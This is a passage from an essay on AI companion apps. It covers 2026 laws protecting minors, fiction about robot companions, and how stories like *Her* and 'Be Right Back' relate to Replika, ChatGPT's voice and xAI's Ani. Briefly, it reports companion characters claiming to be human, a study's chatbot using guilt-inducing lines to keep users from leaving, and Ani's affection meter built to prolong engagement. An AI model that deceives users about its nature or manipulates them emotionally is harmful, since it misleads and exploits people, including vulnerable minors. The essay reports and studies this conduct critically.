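OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’*, reports that it avoids romantic language and doesn't suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. It switches on automatically for users who give their age as 13 to 17. OpenAI also looks for signs, such as the time of day someone uses ChatGPT, that a supposed adult is younger.

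Legislators have gone further. These are some of the main rules that apply to companions, including two American laws that had not yet taken effect in early December 2026.

| Rule | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | November 2025 | A procedure for responding to suicidal statements, and reminders that the companion is not human |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Disclosure that the companion is AI and a suicide protocol. For known minors, break reminders every three hours and measures against sexual content |
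| Australia's online safety codes | March 2026 | Age checks where chatbots can produce sexual or self-harm material |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | 15 July 2026 | No services that induce emotional dependence |
| New York's S9051B | 1 January 2027 | No "unsafe" features, including flattery, for minors or users of unchecked age |
| California's SB 1119 | 1 January 2027, but mostly 1 July | Age checks or child protections for everyone, risk assessments and independent audits |

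Colorado also passed a chatbot law in 2026 that requires age estimation, and Italy banned Replika partly because the app did nothing to keep children out. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes U.S. states as filling a gap left by Congress.

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains how California's second law, SB 1119, replaces the rules for minors in its first, SB 243. Those rules applied only when a company knew that a user was a child, which gave companies a reason not to find out. The new law requires companies to determine everyone's age or treat everyone as a child, and ticking a box that says "I am 18" will probably not be enough. Companies that admit children must also turn off long-term memory and push notifications by default. Without long-term memory, a companion is safer for a child but a worse friend, because it can't remember the child's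 secrets from one week to the next.

Both of California's laws cover any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so they probably include some general assistants. New York's S9051B is even broader. It covers systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses" and exempts narrow uses such as customer service, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). Each violation can cost up to $25,000. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer users a way to prove their age without government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards.

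New York's law lists a dozen unsafe chatbot features, including much of what makes fictional companions appealing. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that a chatbot may not flatter a child, encourage secrecy, or suggest that it has emotions, opinions or a real relationship with them. Klara would probably break this law by telling Josie that she was her friend.

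Companions break such rules easily. In November 2026 Phillips asked several of them whether they were human. A Character.AI version of Oscar Wilde replied that he was "quite human", and a character on another app, Nastia, said it was flesh and blood. Pi, a general conversational assistant, said it was an AI. Characters written as people tend to claim to be people if they stay in role, so companies may have to train them to drop the role when a child asks in order to obey the law.

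### Who should decide?

New York's ban on flattery is hard to apply because the same praise can be encouragement or flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told the Associated Press that some of the law's categories are broad or undefined. She asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company facing a fine for each mistake might make its chatbot cold to teenagers, including those who need kindness.

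Other critics reject the whole approach. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills and warns against "moral panic". Ambrose argues that legislators are copying age checks and bans that failed to make social media safe, and that such measures cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose instead recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Age checks also affect adults, who have to prove their age to talk privately. A California company that excludes minors escapes most of the law's new duties, so it has a reason to shut out all teenagers instead of making a safer product for them.

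The free-speech objection doesn't depend on whether the rules work. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) attacks a federal proposal about chatbots' accuracy, but its argument could also apply to rules about their effect on children. It argues that a developer who shapes a model's replies is editing, much as a newspaper does, and that the Constitution protects editing. If higher courts agree, New York's ban on flattery would be vulnerable because it restricts speech based on content. Requirements to check ages or assess risks would be easier to defend, but courts might still strike them down. Conway declined to decide the free-speech question, and her ruling doesn't bind other courts.

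Companies have their own interest in these arguments. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology firms have tried to shape state rules to exempt some of their main products. The companies' interest doesn't make the arguments wrong, and civil-liberties groups make them too.

There is little experimental evidence to decide between the two sides. Fang's and Kirk's month-long trials recruited adults, so they can't show whether a fourteen-year-old becomes attached more easily or is harmed more by the attachment. The case for special rules rests on the lawsuits, on what reporters have found on the platforms, and on the common view that children need more protection than adults.

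Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, opposes a federal bill, arguing that it would impose one way of raising children on everyone. In Asimov's "Robbie," Gloria's parents also disagree about how to raise a child. Her mother wants the robot gone, while her father thinks it harmless and eventually arranges for Gloria to find it again. They can have that argument because both know Robbie well. According to Garcia's complaint, however, Sewell Setzer's parents did not know what kind of product he was using until after he died.

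## Why did so many stories make the companion a victim or a rebel?

In Asimov's "Robbie", neither of Gloria's parents asks whether the robot likes being a nursemaid. Other writers put the companion's wishes at the centre of the story. In those stories, the companion usually suffers under her owner or turns on him, though one of the earliest robot wives does neither.

### Four companions and what they want

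Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" appeared in *Astounding* in December 1938. Two bachelors, Dave and Phil, buy a household robot in the shape of a woman and add memory coils to make her a better housekeeper. William Shaw recounts the rest in a Strange Horizons essay on artificial women in American science fiction. Dave is too busy to answer Helen's questions, so he leaves her watching a travelogue, which is followed by love stories. She then finds Phil's romantic novels, and when Dave gets home, she throws her arms round him. He lectures her for three hours on her station in life and takes to drink, but eventually marries her. Phil adds lines to her face over the years so that she seems to age, and when Dave dies, she asks Phil to switch her off.

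The robots in Ira Levin's *The Stepford Wives* (1972) have no wishes, so they can't be contented, and the victims are the women they replace. Joanna Eberhart, a photographer who supports women's liberation, moves to a Connecticut town where the wives care only about housework. Her husband joins the local Men's Association, promising to leave if it doesn't admit women within six months. The men are killing their wives and replacing them with machines modeled on a magazine illustrator's sketches, and Joanna becomes one of their victims.

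Sierra Greer tells *Annie Bot* (2024) from the companion's point of view. Annie belongs to Doug, who keeps her in his Manhattan flat in a mode called "Cuddle Bunny", according to the Kirkus Reviews review of the novel. Scientific American's *A Sexbot Gains Sentience in an Eerie New Novel* reports that he used to set her libido at four out of ten on weekdays and seven at weekends. He has since switched her to a mode in which she learns from experience, and she rates his displeasure from one to ten. When she runs away, he brings her back, turns her libido up to the maximum and refuses to touch her for days. Later he proposes to pass her off as human and age her every few years. Annie is appalled by the kind of life that made Helen O'Loy happy, and she leaves as soon as Doug turns off her tracking.

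In Drew Hancock's film *Companion* (2025), Iris thinks she is Josh's girlfriend. She remembers meeting him when he knocked over a display of oranges in a supermarket, but the memory came with the product. Josh controls her from his phone, where he has set her intelligence at 40 per cent. He has also tampered with her so that she will kill a rich man whose money he wants. Iris gets hold of the phone, raises her intelligence to 100 per cent and eventually kills Josh.

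### Stories about women

Feminist critics read these as stories about men's control of women. A husband may hide his wish for an obedient wife, even from himself, but Doug can choose a number. The critic Beverly Friend called "Helen O'Loy" "a blatant statement of woman as mere appendage to man", and thought that Levin had imagined a whole society of Helens. DAME's *Women's Fatal Flaw Has Always Been Their Humanity* (2026) traces the same wish from Shakespeare's shrew to sexbots, and argues that men who can't turn women into objects can use technology to make objects that resemble women.

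Film scholars have found the pattern in recent cinema. *Romancing the Robot* (Rothman, 2023), an undergraduate thesis on *Her*, *Ex Machina*, *Blade Runner 2049* and *Zoe*, argues that ownership works both through the man's control over where his companion may go, as with a pet, and through mass production, which makes her replaceable. *Female Robots and AI in Science Fiction Cinema* (Jones, 2025) describes Ava in *Ex Machina* as a captive who has to prove to two men that she is a marketable, conscious product.

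The dates of the stories support this reading. Julie Wosk's chapter *Paradoxes of Perfection*, from a book on artificial women, begins with two comic stories by women about mechanical housemaids. In M. L. Campbell's 1893 story, the maid wields an axe and chases a policeman. In Elizabeth Bellamy's 1899 story, she sweeps so furiously that she knocks a child over. Wosk connects both stories with unease at the time about fast machines and about the "New Woman", who smoked, cycled and wanted the vote. Levin wrote during the women's liberation movement. In Hollywood's 2004 remake of *The Stepford Wives*, Joanna survives by pretending to be a robot.

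Critics disagree about "Helen O'Loy". Asimov recalls in *The Complete Robot* that the story touched him because Helen "was everything a loyal wife should be". Dominick Grace, in a 1993 article that Shaw discusses, thinks del Rey was mocking the men, who broke up with their girlfriends over what to watch. Phil, who tells the story, admits to adolescent taste. Shaw takes Helen's side. When Phil tells Helen that a man wants flesh and blood, she answers that she is a woman to herself, and a reader in 2025 may hear a trans girl whom nobody believes. Del Rey probably didn't intend that reading, but it shows how easily readers side with a machine when someone insults it.

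Katherine Cross, writing in Flash Art, traces the rebellions to a fear that robots will get tired of being oppressed. Films such as *Ex Machina* seem to be about what will happen when robots no longer need us, but she thinks this fear is deeper. DeFalco, in *What do sex robots want?*, is less sure that revolt changes much, and argues that fictional sex robots assert themselves but also restore the hierarchy that ranked them below humans.

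A sympathetic robot also creates a problem for feminists. Lelia Erscoi, Annelies Kleinherenbrink and Olivia Guest named their 2023 paper, "Pygmalion Displacement: When Humanising AI Dehumanises Women", after the mythical king who preferred his statue to real women, and they find the same preference in science fiction and recent technology (*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, 2025). One danger they identify is "diminishment via false equivalence", in which comparing women and machines trivialises what women suffer. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) gives the example of Miquela, a computer-generated Instagram personality whose makers released a video in 2019 about "her" experience of sexual harassment. Many people found the video exploitative.

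Hancock's film and the Miquela video both present a machine as an abused woman. A SlashFilm reviewer, in *Companion Continues A Hot-Button Horror Trend That's More Relevant Than Ever*, writes of having "been Iris" with controlling partners, so for that viewer the robot stands for a person. Miquela's makers, by contrast, used a person's suffering to make their product more interesting.

### Older habits of the genre

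Men's control of women can't explain every robot victim or rebel. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" from the Czech for forced labour, ends in an uprising of male and female workers. David, the robot child in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, is abandoned by a mother. Asimov thought that most robot stories before 1939 were either Robot-as-Menace or Robot-as-Pathos, in which cruel people mistreat lovable machines. A writer who made the robot a girlfriend could therefore borrow either plot.

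Cruelty also helps a writer convince an audience that the robot has a mind. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) found that people credited a robot with more capacity for pain when someone deliberately harmed it than when nobody did. The robot's ability to detect and simulate emotions made no clear difference to this effect. In Greer's novel, Doug's punishment of Annie probably does more to persuade readers that she feels something than an account of her circuits would.

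### The settings came true, the revolt did not

The stories' most accurate forecast is that owners can adjust their companions. Replika's users can do this, and SlashFilm reports that another app, Eva AI, launched in 2023 with the slogan "Control it all the way you want to". But Greer and Hancock were writing after such apps had appeared, so this was easy to predict. They also gave owners more power than real users have. Josh decides how clever Iris is, whereas Luka, the company behind Replika, changed Travis Butterworth's companion, Lily Rose, without asking him.

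Annie's chart of Doug's displeasure nearly matches a real mechanism, training on users' ratings. But Annie watches one man and adapts because she is afraid of him, while preference training uses ratings from many customers and does not depend on fear.

The oldest of the four stories contains the most surprising correct guess. Helen's owners wanted a housekeeper, but she is affectionate because she has absorbed a great many love stories. A language model also gets its romantic lines from text that people wrote for other purposes, such as the novels Chai used. Del Rey needed a quick comic explanation and didn't imagine a company doing this on purpose, but 79 years before Replika he described a cause of the machine's behaviour that turned out to be real.

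No companion app has rebelled against its owner as Iris does. The closest thing was probably in 2023, when Luka's filter made Replikas refuse sex as if by their own choice.

The harms documented so far require only a user, a trained model and a company selling access to it. In experiments for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas's team had a chatbot answer people who wanted to leave with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" Annie could have said that to Doug and meant it. In the experiment, the researchers chose the line as a tactic, and it could make someone feel guilty without the chatbot feeling lonely. In a 2024 post that Shaw quotes, Michael Atleson, a lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission, warned companies not to misrepresent their products, since "your AI girlfriends are neither girls nor friends".

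AI companions have scaled very well in real life. Manoli and colleagues cite figures of 2 million Replika users in early 2018 and more than 30 million by August 2024. Yet Shaw concludes from the stories that the AI girlfriend "cannot scale", because the arrangement always collapses. Helen becomes an ordinary wife, Annie leaves, and even Stepford gets a reputation for being unsociable. A rebellion gives a plot its ending, but many real users lose interest, and other users take their place.

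### Could the companion be a victim after all?

Some users think their companion is a captive. Kuyda told Reuters in 2022 that Luka heard almost every day from people who believed their Replika was conscious, and that some said it had complained of abuse by the company's engineers. She blamed leading questions. Many of the users Manoli and colleagues interviewed thought theirs was not conscious, however attached they were to it.

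Researchers have not settled whether AI can be conscious. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with the main scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. A year later Long, Jeff Sebo and others argued that conscious AI was a realistic possibility in the near future and that companies should prepare for it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on properties of living things, in which case a better chatbot would be no closer to having it.

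A companion's statements about itself can't settle whether it is conscious. A model given the persona of a frightened prisoner will beg for release if it stays in character, and training can equally teach a model to deny having feelings. Fiction may therefore have prepared people badly even if companions can be conscious. Annie and Iris resent their treatment, so the reader knows that something is wrong. But a conscious companion trained to please its owner might tell him that it was happy. Helen O'Loy, whom Asimov found so touching, would be the harder case, because people would have to decide whether her contentment counts for anything when other people's choices produced it.

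### Does cruelty to a companion carry over to people?

Even if the machine isn't conscious, dominating it might make a man treat women worse. Hancock told SlashFilm that he wondered whether people living with phones that looked human would begin to "objectify everything". Tara Hunter of Full Stop Australia, which works against sexual and domestic violence, has called the idea of a perfect partner who can be controlled "really frightening", because the belief that men can control women is one cause of violence.

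Some users abuse their companions, but it is hard to say how many. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) ran an automatic filter over conversations shared on Reddit and found extremely harmful content in about 27 per cent of them. That figure includes the chatbots' messages as well as the users'. The filter also counts sexual content as harmful, along with harassment, self-harm and violence, so some of what it flagged may be consensual erotica. Companies do not release the private conversations that would give a better estimate.

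Guingrich and Graziano, in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024), describe two ways the abuse might affect other people. A man who screams at his companion might feel relieved and be gentler with his wife, or he might get used to screaming. They think the evidence favours the second. *If it doesn't have a soul, it doesn't hurt?* (2026) agrees, citing research in which venting anger, even at a symbolic target, tended to increase later aggression. But its own survey measured bullying and chatbot use only once, so it can't show which came first.

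Lima and Morisseau are more sceptical, noting that researchers have largely reassessed similar fears about video games. In one early study, people insulted a chatbot called Jabberwacky more often and more aggressively than people insult each other, and the researchers concluded that the users knew their words were harmless. Another study found that people who abused robots online were also more abusive in their other tweets. The researchers put this down to some people being more antisocial in general, although the habit could also be spreading. General antisociality may also explain why a man is unpleasant to both his wife and his Replika.

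Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning how people treat a machine. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), some participants blamed ChatGPT for poor work and others encouraged it to feel proud. Participants then wrote an email, without AI, to an imaginary subordinate who had skipped a required test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion than those who had praised it (2.21 against 1.38 on average). This difference appeared within minutes and in a single email. Because the comparison was between blame and praise, praising ChatGPT may have made people kinder, rather than blaming it making them harsher.

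The largest experiments used simple game-playing bots. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 Americans play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other. Every first partner was a bot, but the researchers told half the participants that theirs was a person. Everyone then played with a real person. In the first experiment, participants who thought they had played a bot had about half the odds of cooperating with the new partner as those who thought they had played a person. That would lower a 50 per cent chance of cooperating to about 32 per cent.

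This is good evidence that dealing with a machine can briefly affect how people treat one another. It is weaker evidence about Josh and Iris, since the participants had no relationship with the bot and didn't choose to be cruel to it. A companion's effects could be weaker than a game's, because its owner may keep it separate from his relationships with people, or stronger, because he repeats the behaviour every night. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a longer study in which people who saw their companion as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with others. Those effects were self-reported, and such effects can also be good. In a survey of teenagers that the review cites, 18 per cent used companions to practise social interactions. None of these studies followed people who dominate a companion to see how they later treated a partner.

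If the habit does spread, companies could make companions that object. In 2022 the soap brand Lux released an add-on that made Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, answer insults with insults, and in 2024 Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released one that explains why an insult is sexist. Lima and Morisseau expect lectures like these to backfire, because people who feel controlled often do more of what they were told not to do.

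One of Harrell and Traeger's programs cooperated when the participant did and stopped, without lecturing, when the participant stopped. Participants who first played with this program had about three times the odds of cooperating with the next person as those whose first partner had played at random. Those whose first partner had always cooperated had a little under twice the odds of the random group, though the margins of error overlap. A companion that became less friendly when its owner was cruel might therefore be better practice for living with people than one that forgave everything, but it would be harder to sell to someone like Josh.

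## Did the stories predict the apps or help to create them?

In February 2013 an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* showed a woman talking to software that imitated her dead partner. Three years later Eugenia Kuyda built a chatbot from a dead friend's messages, and her company, Luka, went on to make Replika. If Kuyda got the idea from the episode, then its writer, Charlie Brooker, helped to bring the chatbot about, which makes it weaker evidence that he foresaw anything. But a company that copies a device from a story can't also copy how its customers will feel about it, so Brooker might deserve more credit for predicting how grieving people would respond to the chatbot than for predicting the chatbot itself.

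### "Be Right Back"

In the episode, Ash dies in a car accident the day after he and Martha move to the country. A friend signs Martha up for a service that imitates the dead using their old messages and social media posts. Martha is furious, but she tries it after learning she is pregnant. She starts with typed messages and moves on to phone calls, neglecting her sister for them. Then she gets a synthetic body that looks almost exactly like Ash.

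The body disappoints her because it is too obliging and has none of Ash's faults. When she orders it out of the house one night, it goes, and she is annoyed because Ash would have argued. She takes it to a cliff and tells it to jump, and it prepares to obey. When she complains that Ash wouldn't have, it begs for its life, again doing what she wants. Years later she keeps it in the attic, where her daughter visits it at weekends.

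Brooker also considered a harsher plot in which Martha would run out of credit and have to top up, and he thinks the crew filmed it. That scene would have resembled the experience of the BIMOBIMO user who had to buy more messages to win back her angry AI boyfriend.

### Kuyda's chatbot

Roman Mazurenko, an entrepreneur and Kuyda's closest friend, died in November 2015 when a speeding car hit him in Moscow. The Week's *Her best friend died. So she rebuilt him* describes how she made a chatbot from his messages. At the time, Luka ran a messaging app whose first chatbot booked restaurant tables. Ten of Mazurenko's friends and relatives, including his parents, contributed more than 8,000 lines of his messages. Kuyda's engineers had trained a neural network on 30 million lines of Russian text, and they tuned it to use Mazurenko's own words whenever they would work as an answer. When Kuyda asked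 the chatbot who its best friend was, it replied, "Don't show your insecurities," which she thought sounded like him.

Kuyda released the Mazurenko chatbot in May 2016. Four friends told her it disturbed them and refused to use it. Mazurenko's mother was grateful for it, while his father found it hard to read replies from a program that sometimes answered wrongly. Many users told it things they had never had time to tell Mazurenko, and Kuyda concluded that its main purpose was to listen.

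Kuyda saw "Be Right Back" after Mazurenko died and had mixed feelings about it. In 2016 she wondered whether such a chatbot helped people let go, "or is it just having a dead person in your attic?" One of Mazurenko's friends told her publicly that she had failed to learn the episode's lesson. The MIT Press Reader's *Chatting With the Dead* says the episode inspired her to make the chatbot. In her own 2016 account, the idea came to her while she was rereading his messages. Both could be true, but her team had already built chatbots that imitated characters from a television comedy, so they didn't need the episode to show them the technique. *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) lists Kuyda among the makers who have acknowledged drawing on fiction but doesn't say what she took from it.

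Kuyda first planned Replika as a mixture of diary and personal assistant. It would learn to text like its user, might one day argue with the cable company on the user's behalf, and would survive the user's death. This is close to Brooker's idea, except that people would prepare their own copies before they died. Luka eventually sold a new character instead, which avoided Martha's problem because a new character has no original to fall short of. But when Luka changed its companions in 2023, long-standing users could compare them with the earlier versions, and some, such as Travis Butterworth, made much the same complaint as Martha.

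Replika's readiness to approve of its users probably owes more to psychotherapy than to television. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview recorded soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, called Carl Rogers's *On Becoming a Person* probably the most important book for Replika. Rogers, an American psychotherapist, believed that people grow when a therapist accepts them completely and tries to understand them deeply. Kuyda noted that he also wanted the therapist to be as genuine as possible. That is hard to combine with Replika's promise to be "Always on your side".

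### *Her* at Luka and OpenAI

In the same interview, Kuyda said that she had started her company before *Her* came out, and that the film convinced her she was working on the right thing. According to The Week, she had been building Luka for about two years when Mazurenko died, so she must have started close to the film's release in late 2013. The film may therefore have encouraged her from nearly the beginning, though her company was then far from selling romance. She also wanted to improve on the film's design. Theodore has to show Samantha the world through his phone's camera, which Kuyda found awkward, and she preferred to make an animated Replika appear in the user's own room.

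On 13 May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that people could talk to aloud and interrupt, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, drew attention to the film *Her* by posting the single word "her". Popular Science's *OpenAI pulls ChatGPT voice that’s totally ‘not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson’* (2024) calls *Her* his favourite film. Many listeners thought that Sky, one of ChatGPT's five voices, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played Samantha in the film. Johansson said that Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT the previous September, telling her that people would find her voice comforting. She had declined, and he asked again just before the launch. She was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" when she heard the demonstration. Her lawyers wrote two letters asking how OpenAI had created the voice, and the company stopped using it on 19 May.

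OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives a timeline. The company's casting agency advertised for actors on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions in under a week. OpenAI chose five actors and recorded them in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson on 11 September, about becoming a sixth voice. In The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, the agent for Sky's voice actor says OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or the film. Reporters listened to the actor's first voice test and found her natural voice identical to Sky's.

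These dates are strong evidence that OpenAI did not hire an imitator after Johansson refused. They don't show whether anyone had Samantha in mind when the company asked for a "warm, engaging" voice. Either way, Altman tried to hire the actress who played Samantha and then used the film's title to promote his product. The Conversation says there is "little doubt" that the film influenced OpenAI's developers. But its evidence is Altman's post and the company's promotional videos, which show how OpenAI presented the model rather than how engineers built it.

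### Ani

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Ani on 14 July 2025 for paying users of its chatbot, Grok. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* describes her as a possessive, anime-style goth girlfriend. Kocpc, a Taiwanese technology site, explains that a meter at the side of the screen shows her affection score. The score rises as the user chats with her, compliments her and spends time with her, and her replies become more emotional as it rises. One early user complained in Japanese that only flirting, not ordinary conversation, moved the meter.

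*Grok's new AI companion Ani reminds fans of Misa Amane* (Mahaksh, 2025) reported that fans quickly noticed Ani's resemblance to Misa, a character in the manga and anime series *Death Note*. Misa is a human who adores a murderer, and he exploits her devotion. The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk adds anime girl companion to Grok AI* (2025) says that xAI designed Ani to resemble Misa, but it doesn't give a clear source for the claim. The launch posts by Musk that Gizmodo quotes don't name any fictional character as the basis for Ani.

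Ani's affection score has a closer precedent in dating simulation games, where players choose what to say to make a character fonder of them and unlock new scenes. These games had sold for decades, so xAI did not need a film to learn that people will work for a character's approval. The score makes users try to please Ani while she tries to please them, which gives them another reason to keep talking.

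The table grades each link by whether the maker stated it, others reported it, or the only evidence is a resemblance.

| Possible link | Grade |
|---|---|
| Kuyda got the idea for her chatbot from "Be Right Back" | Reported by others |
| *Her* encouraged Kuyda to continue with her company | Stated by the maker |
| OpenAI presented GPT-4o's voice as something like *Her* | Stated by the maker, in one word |
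| OpenAI chose the Sky voice to sound like Samantha | Only a resemblance, and OpenAI denies it |
| xAI modelled Ani on Misa Amane | Reported by others, with no clear source |
| xAI took the affection score from dating games | Only a resemblance |

None of the stated links between the stories and the apps concerns how a company trains its companions or charges for them. The stories are therefore more likely to have helped create the matches in theme than the matches in mechanism. A founder may well have learned from *Her* that a lonely man could love a voice, but the film contains nothing about reward models to copy.

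### Why copy the appeal and not the warning?

David Kirby, who studies science in film, calls some fictional inventions diegetic prototypes. "Diegetic" means belonging to the world of the story, where the invention works and people treat it as ordinary. The audience therefore sees a technology that looks workable, useful and harmless before anyone has built it. One of Kirby's examples is *Minority Report* (2002), in which a detective controls a computer by moving his gloved hands. John Underkoffler, a researcher from MIT, designed the gestures for the film and later co-founded a company that built real systems of this kind.

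Samantha is a very good diegetic prototype. Theodore needs company, she understands him from the first conversation, and he seems better for having known her. "Be Right Back" shows the need and a working device just as well, but the device does Martha no good. A founder can accept that people need such a device and that it could work, and still disagree with Brooker about whether it would help them. Viewers also won't believe that somebody loves a companion unless they find it attractive themselves, so even a film meant as a warning may spend most of its length showing how pleasant the companion is.

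Makers can also read a warning as encouragement. In the podcast interview, Kuyda said that people miss the most important part of *Her*, which comes after Samantha leaves, when Theodore finally writes an honest letter to his ex-wife and sits on a roof with his neighbour. For Kuyda, the film is about learning to feel deeply connected, and the companion prepares Theodore for other people. PopMatters' *In Love with 'Her' Hallucination in Our Era of Rising AI* rejects that reading because it leaves out Theodore's distress and his withdrawal from human company. The essay adds that the hopeful reading gives companies "an appealing rationale" for building such companions, and it calls the film "far more influential than predictive".

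But Kuyda was aware of the warning. She asked in the same interview why anybody with a perfect AI friend would choose another human, and said this was perhaps her main source of anxiety. She admitted that such a friend might leave people more disconnected from one another. That harm was hard for Luka to measure. Replika's main measure at the time was the share of conversations that made people feel better. A model chose the best of several candidate replies, much as Chai's app did. About one reply in five came from GPT-3, which had raised that measure by three or four percentage points. The measure could show whether a user felt comforted that night, but not whether he had stopped ringing his brother over the past two years, which is the kind of harm that *Her* and "Be Right Back" show.

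### What people imagine without a film in front of them

The influence of any one story is hard to isolate because the idea is widespread. In June 2019, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, Beguš asked 250 Americans on a crowdworking site to continue a story in 150 to 500 words. Half received a prompt in which a human creates an artificial human and falls in love with it; the other half received one in which a second human falls in love with the creation. In March 2023, she gave the same prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote 40 stories each.

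| | 250 human stories | 80 GPT stories |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness as a theme | 25 stories | None |
| Grief as a theme | 11 stories | None |
| A woman as the creator | 10% | 25% |
| A same-sex relationship | 7.3% | 12.5% |

All the stories involved a scientific or technological invention, and the human writers usually made the artificial human female. When asked about their influences, ten people named *Her*, eight named *Ex Machina* and one named "Be Right Back". A 41-year-old man wrote about David, who loses Amy in a fire and buys her copy the same jeans and sweaters that Amy used to wear. The copy struggles with philosophical questions over wine, and David knows that she isn't Amy. The plot is nearly that of "Be Right Back", but the writer began with *Ex Machina* in mind. If he could reach the idea without starting from "Be Right Back", Kuyda could have reached it by rereading her friend's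 messages.

The models, both now obsolete, wrote much more cheerful stories. Love between a human and a machine seldom failed, and the endings usually offered a moral such as "love knows no boundaries". GPT-4 gave women and same-sex couples larger parts than the human writers did, which Beguš attributes to additional training. She didn't test why the stories were so optimistic. Preference training could be one reason, if raters liked uplifting endings, but the prompts and default settings may also have mattered.

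The models could recognise the darker stories. Beguš gave them short passages with a character's name removed and asked them to supply it, and they recognised "The Sandman", *Her*, *Blade Runner 2049*, *Black Mirror* and many others. Fiction can therefore influence a companion app even if nobody at the company has seen the films, because a model playing a devoted girlfriend can draw on Samantha from *Her* and Joi from *Blade Runner 2049*, along with a vast number of other texts. The test shows only that the models could recognise these works, not how much of a companion's conversation comes from them.

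### Would the apps exist anyway?

The rival explanation is that people wanted company and language models became cheap enough to provide it. On this view, the stories resemble the apps because both came from the same wish.

Influence also ran from chatbots to fiction. Before writing "Be Right Back", Brooker had read about ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Its creator's secretary was soon having a very personal conversation with it. ELIZA was also the most famous chatbot Kuyda's team learned about when they started. ELIZA therefore influenced both the episode and Replika, which would probably have had something in common even if Kuyda had never seen the episode. Spike Jonze, who wrote and directed *Her*, had talked to a chatbot called ALICE nearly a decade before his film came out. To that extent, both writers were describing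 something people already did, as Le Guin thought science fiction should.

The Conversation calls this exchange a "sci-fi feedback loop" and traces a longer one through virtual reality. Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* inspired attempts to build a virtual world, including the game Second Life. Ernest Cline spent a lot of time in that game before writing the novel *Ready Player One*, and staff at the headset company Oculus received copies of his book. Influence ran in both directions, so it makes little sense to credit the whole idea to either the novelists or the engineers.

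The timing also favours the rival explanation. Kuyda told Cool Hunting in 2016 that people get attached to dogs and to Tamagotchis, the egg-shaped electronic pets of the 1990s, and that they kept returning to a chatbot called Marfa. People already wanted artificial companions, but the software was poor. Google released TensorFlow, a free machine-learning toolkit that Luka used, two weeks before Mazurenko died. According to Kuyda, models that write new sentences were too weak for Replika to use until GPT-2, and by the time of GPT-3 they were outperforming its scripts. The growth of companion apps followed these improvements more closely than it followed the release of *Her*. The film may still have contributed, since a founder might have seen it in 2013 and waited years for software good enough to imitate it.

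The customers are also not much like Theodore, who has a professional job and the latest technology. Kuyda told Fortune (2024) that many of Replika's customers are women, and in the earlier podcast interview she said that its most active users lived in small towns and that many had very old Android phones. This is only weak evidence against the film's influence, because people can enjoy a film without resembling its hero, but it does suggest that the companies found a much broader demand than the film showed.

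Some users have made their own companions rather than wait for a company to design one. Xie (2024), in *Open AI-Romance with ChatGPT, Ready for Your Cyborg Lover?*, studied a Chinese student who treated ChatGPT as her boyfriend and posted their conversations online. By July 2024 she had more than 944,000 followers, and many were trying to set up similar boyfriends, some of them improving their English to do so. The student's example was more persuasive than the film *Her*, which could also have given them the idea, because she was real and they could watch her introduce the boyfriend to her mother.
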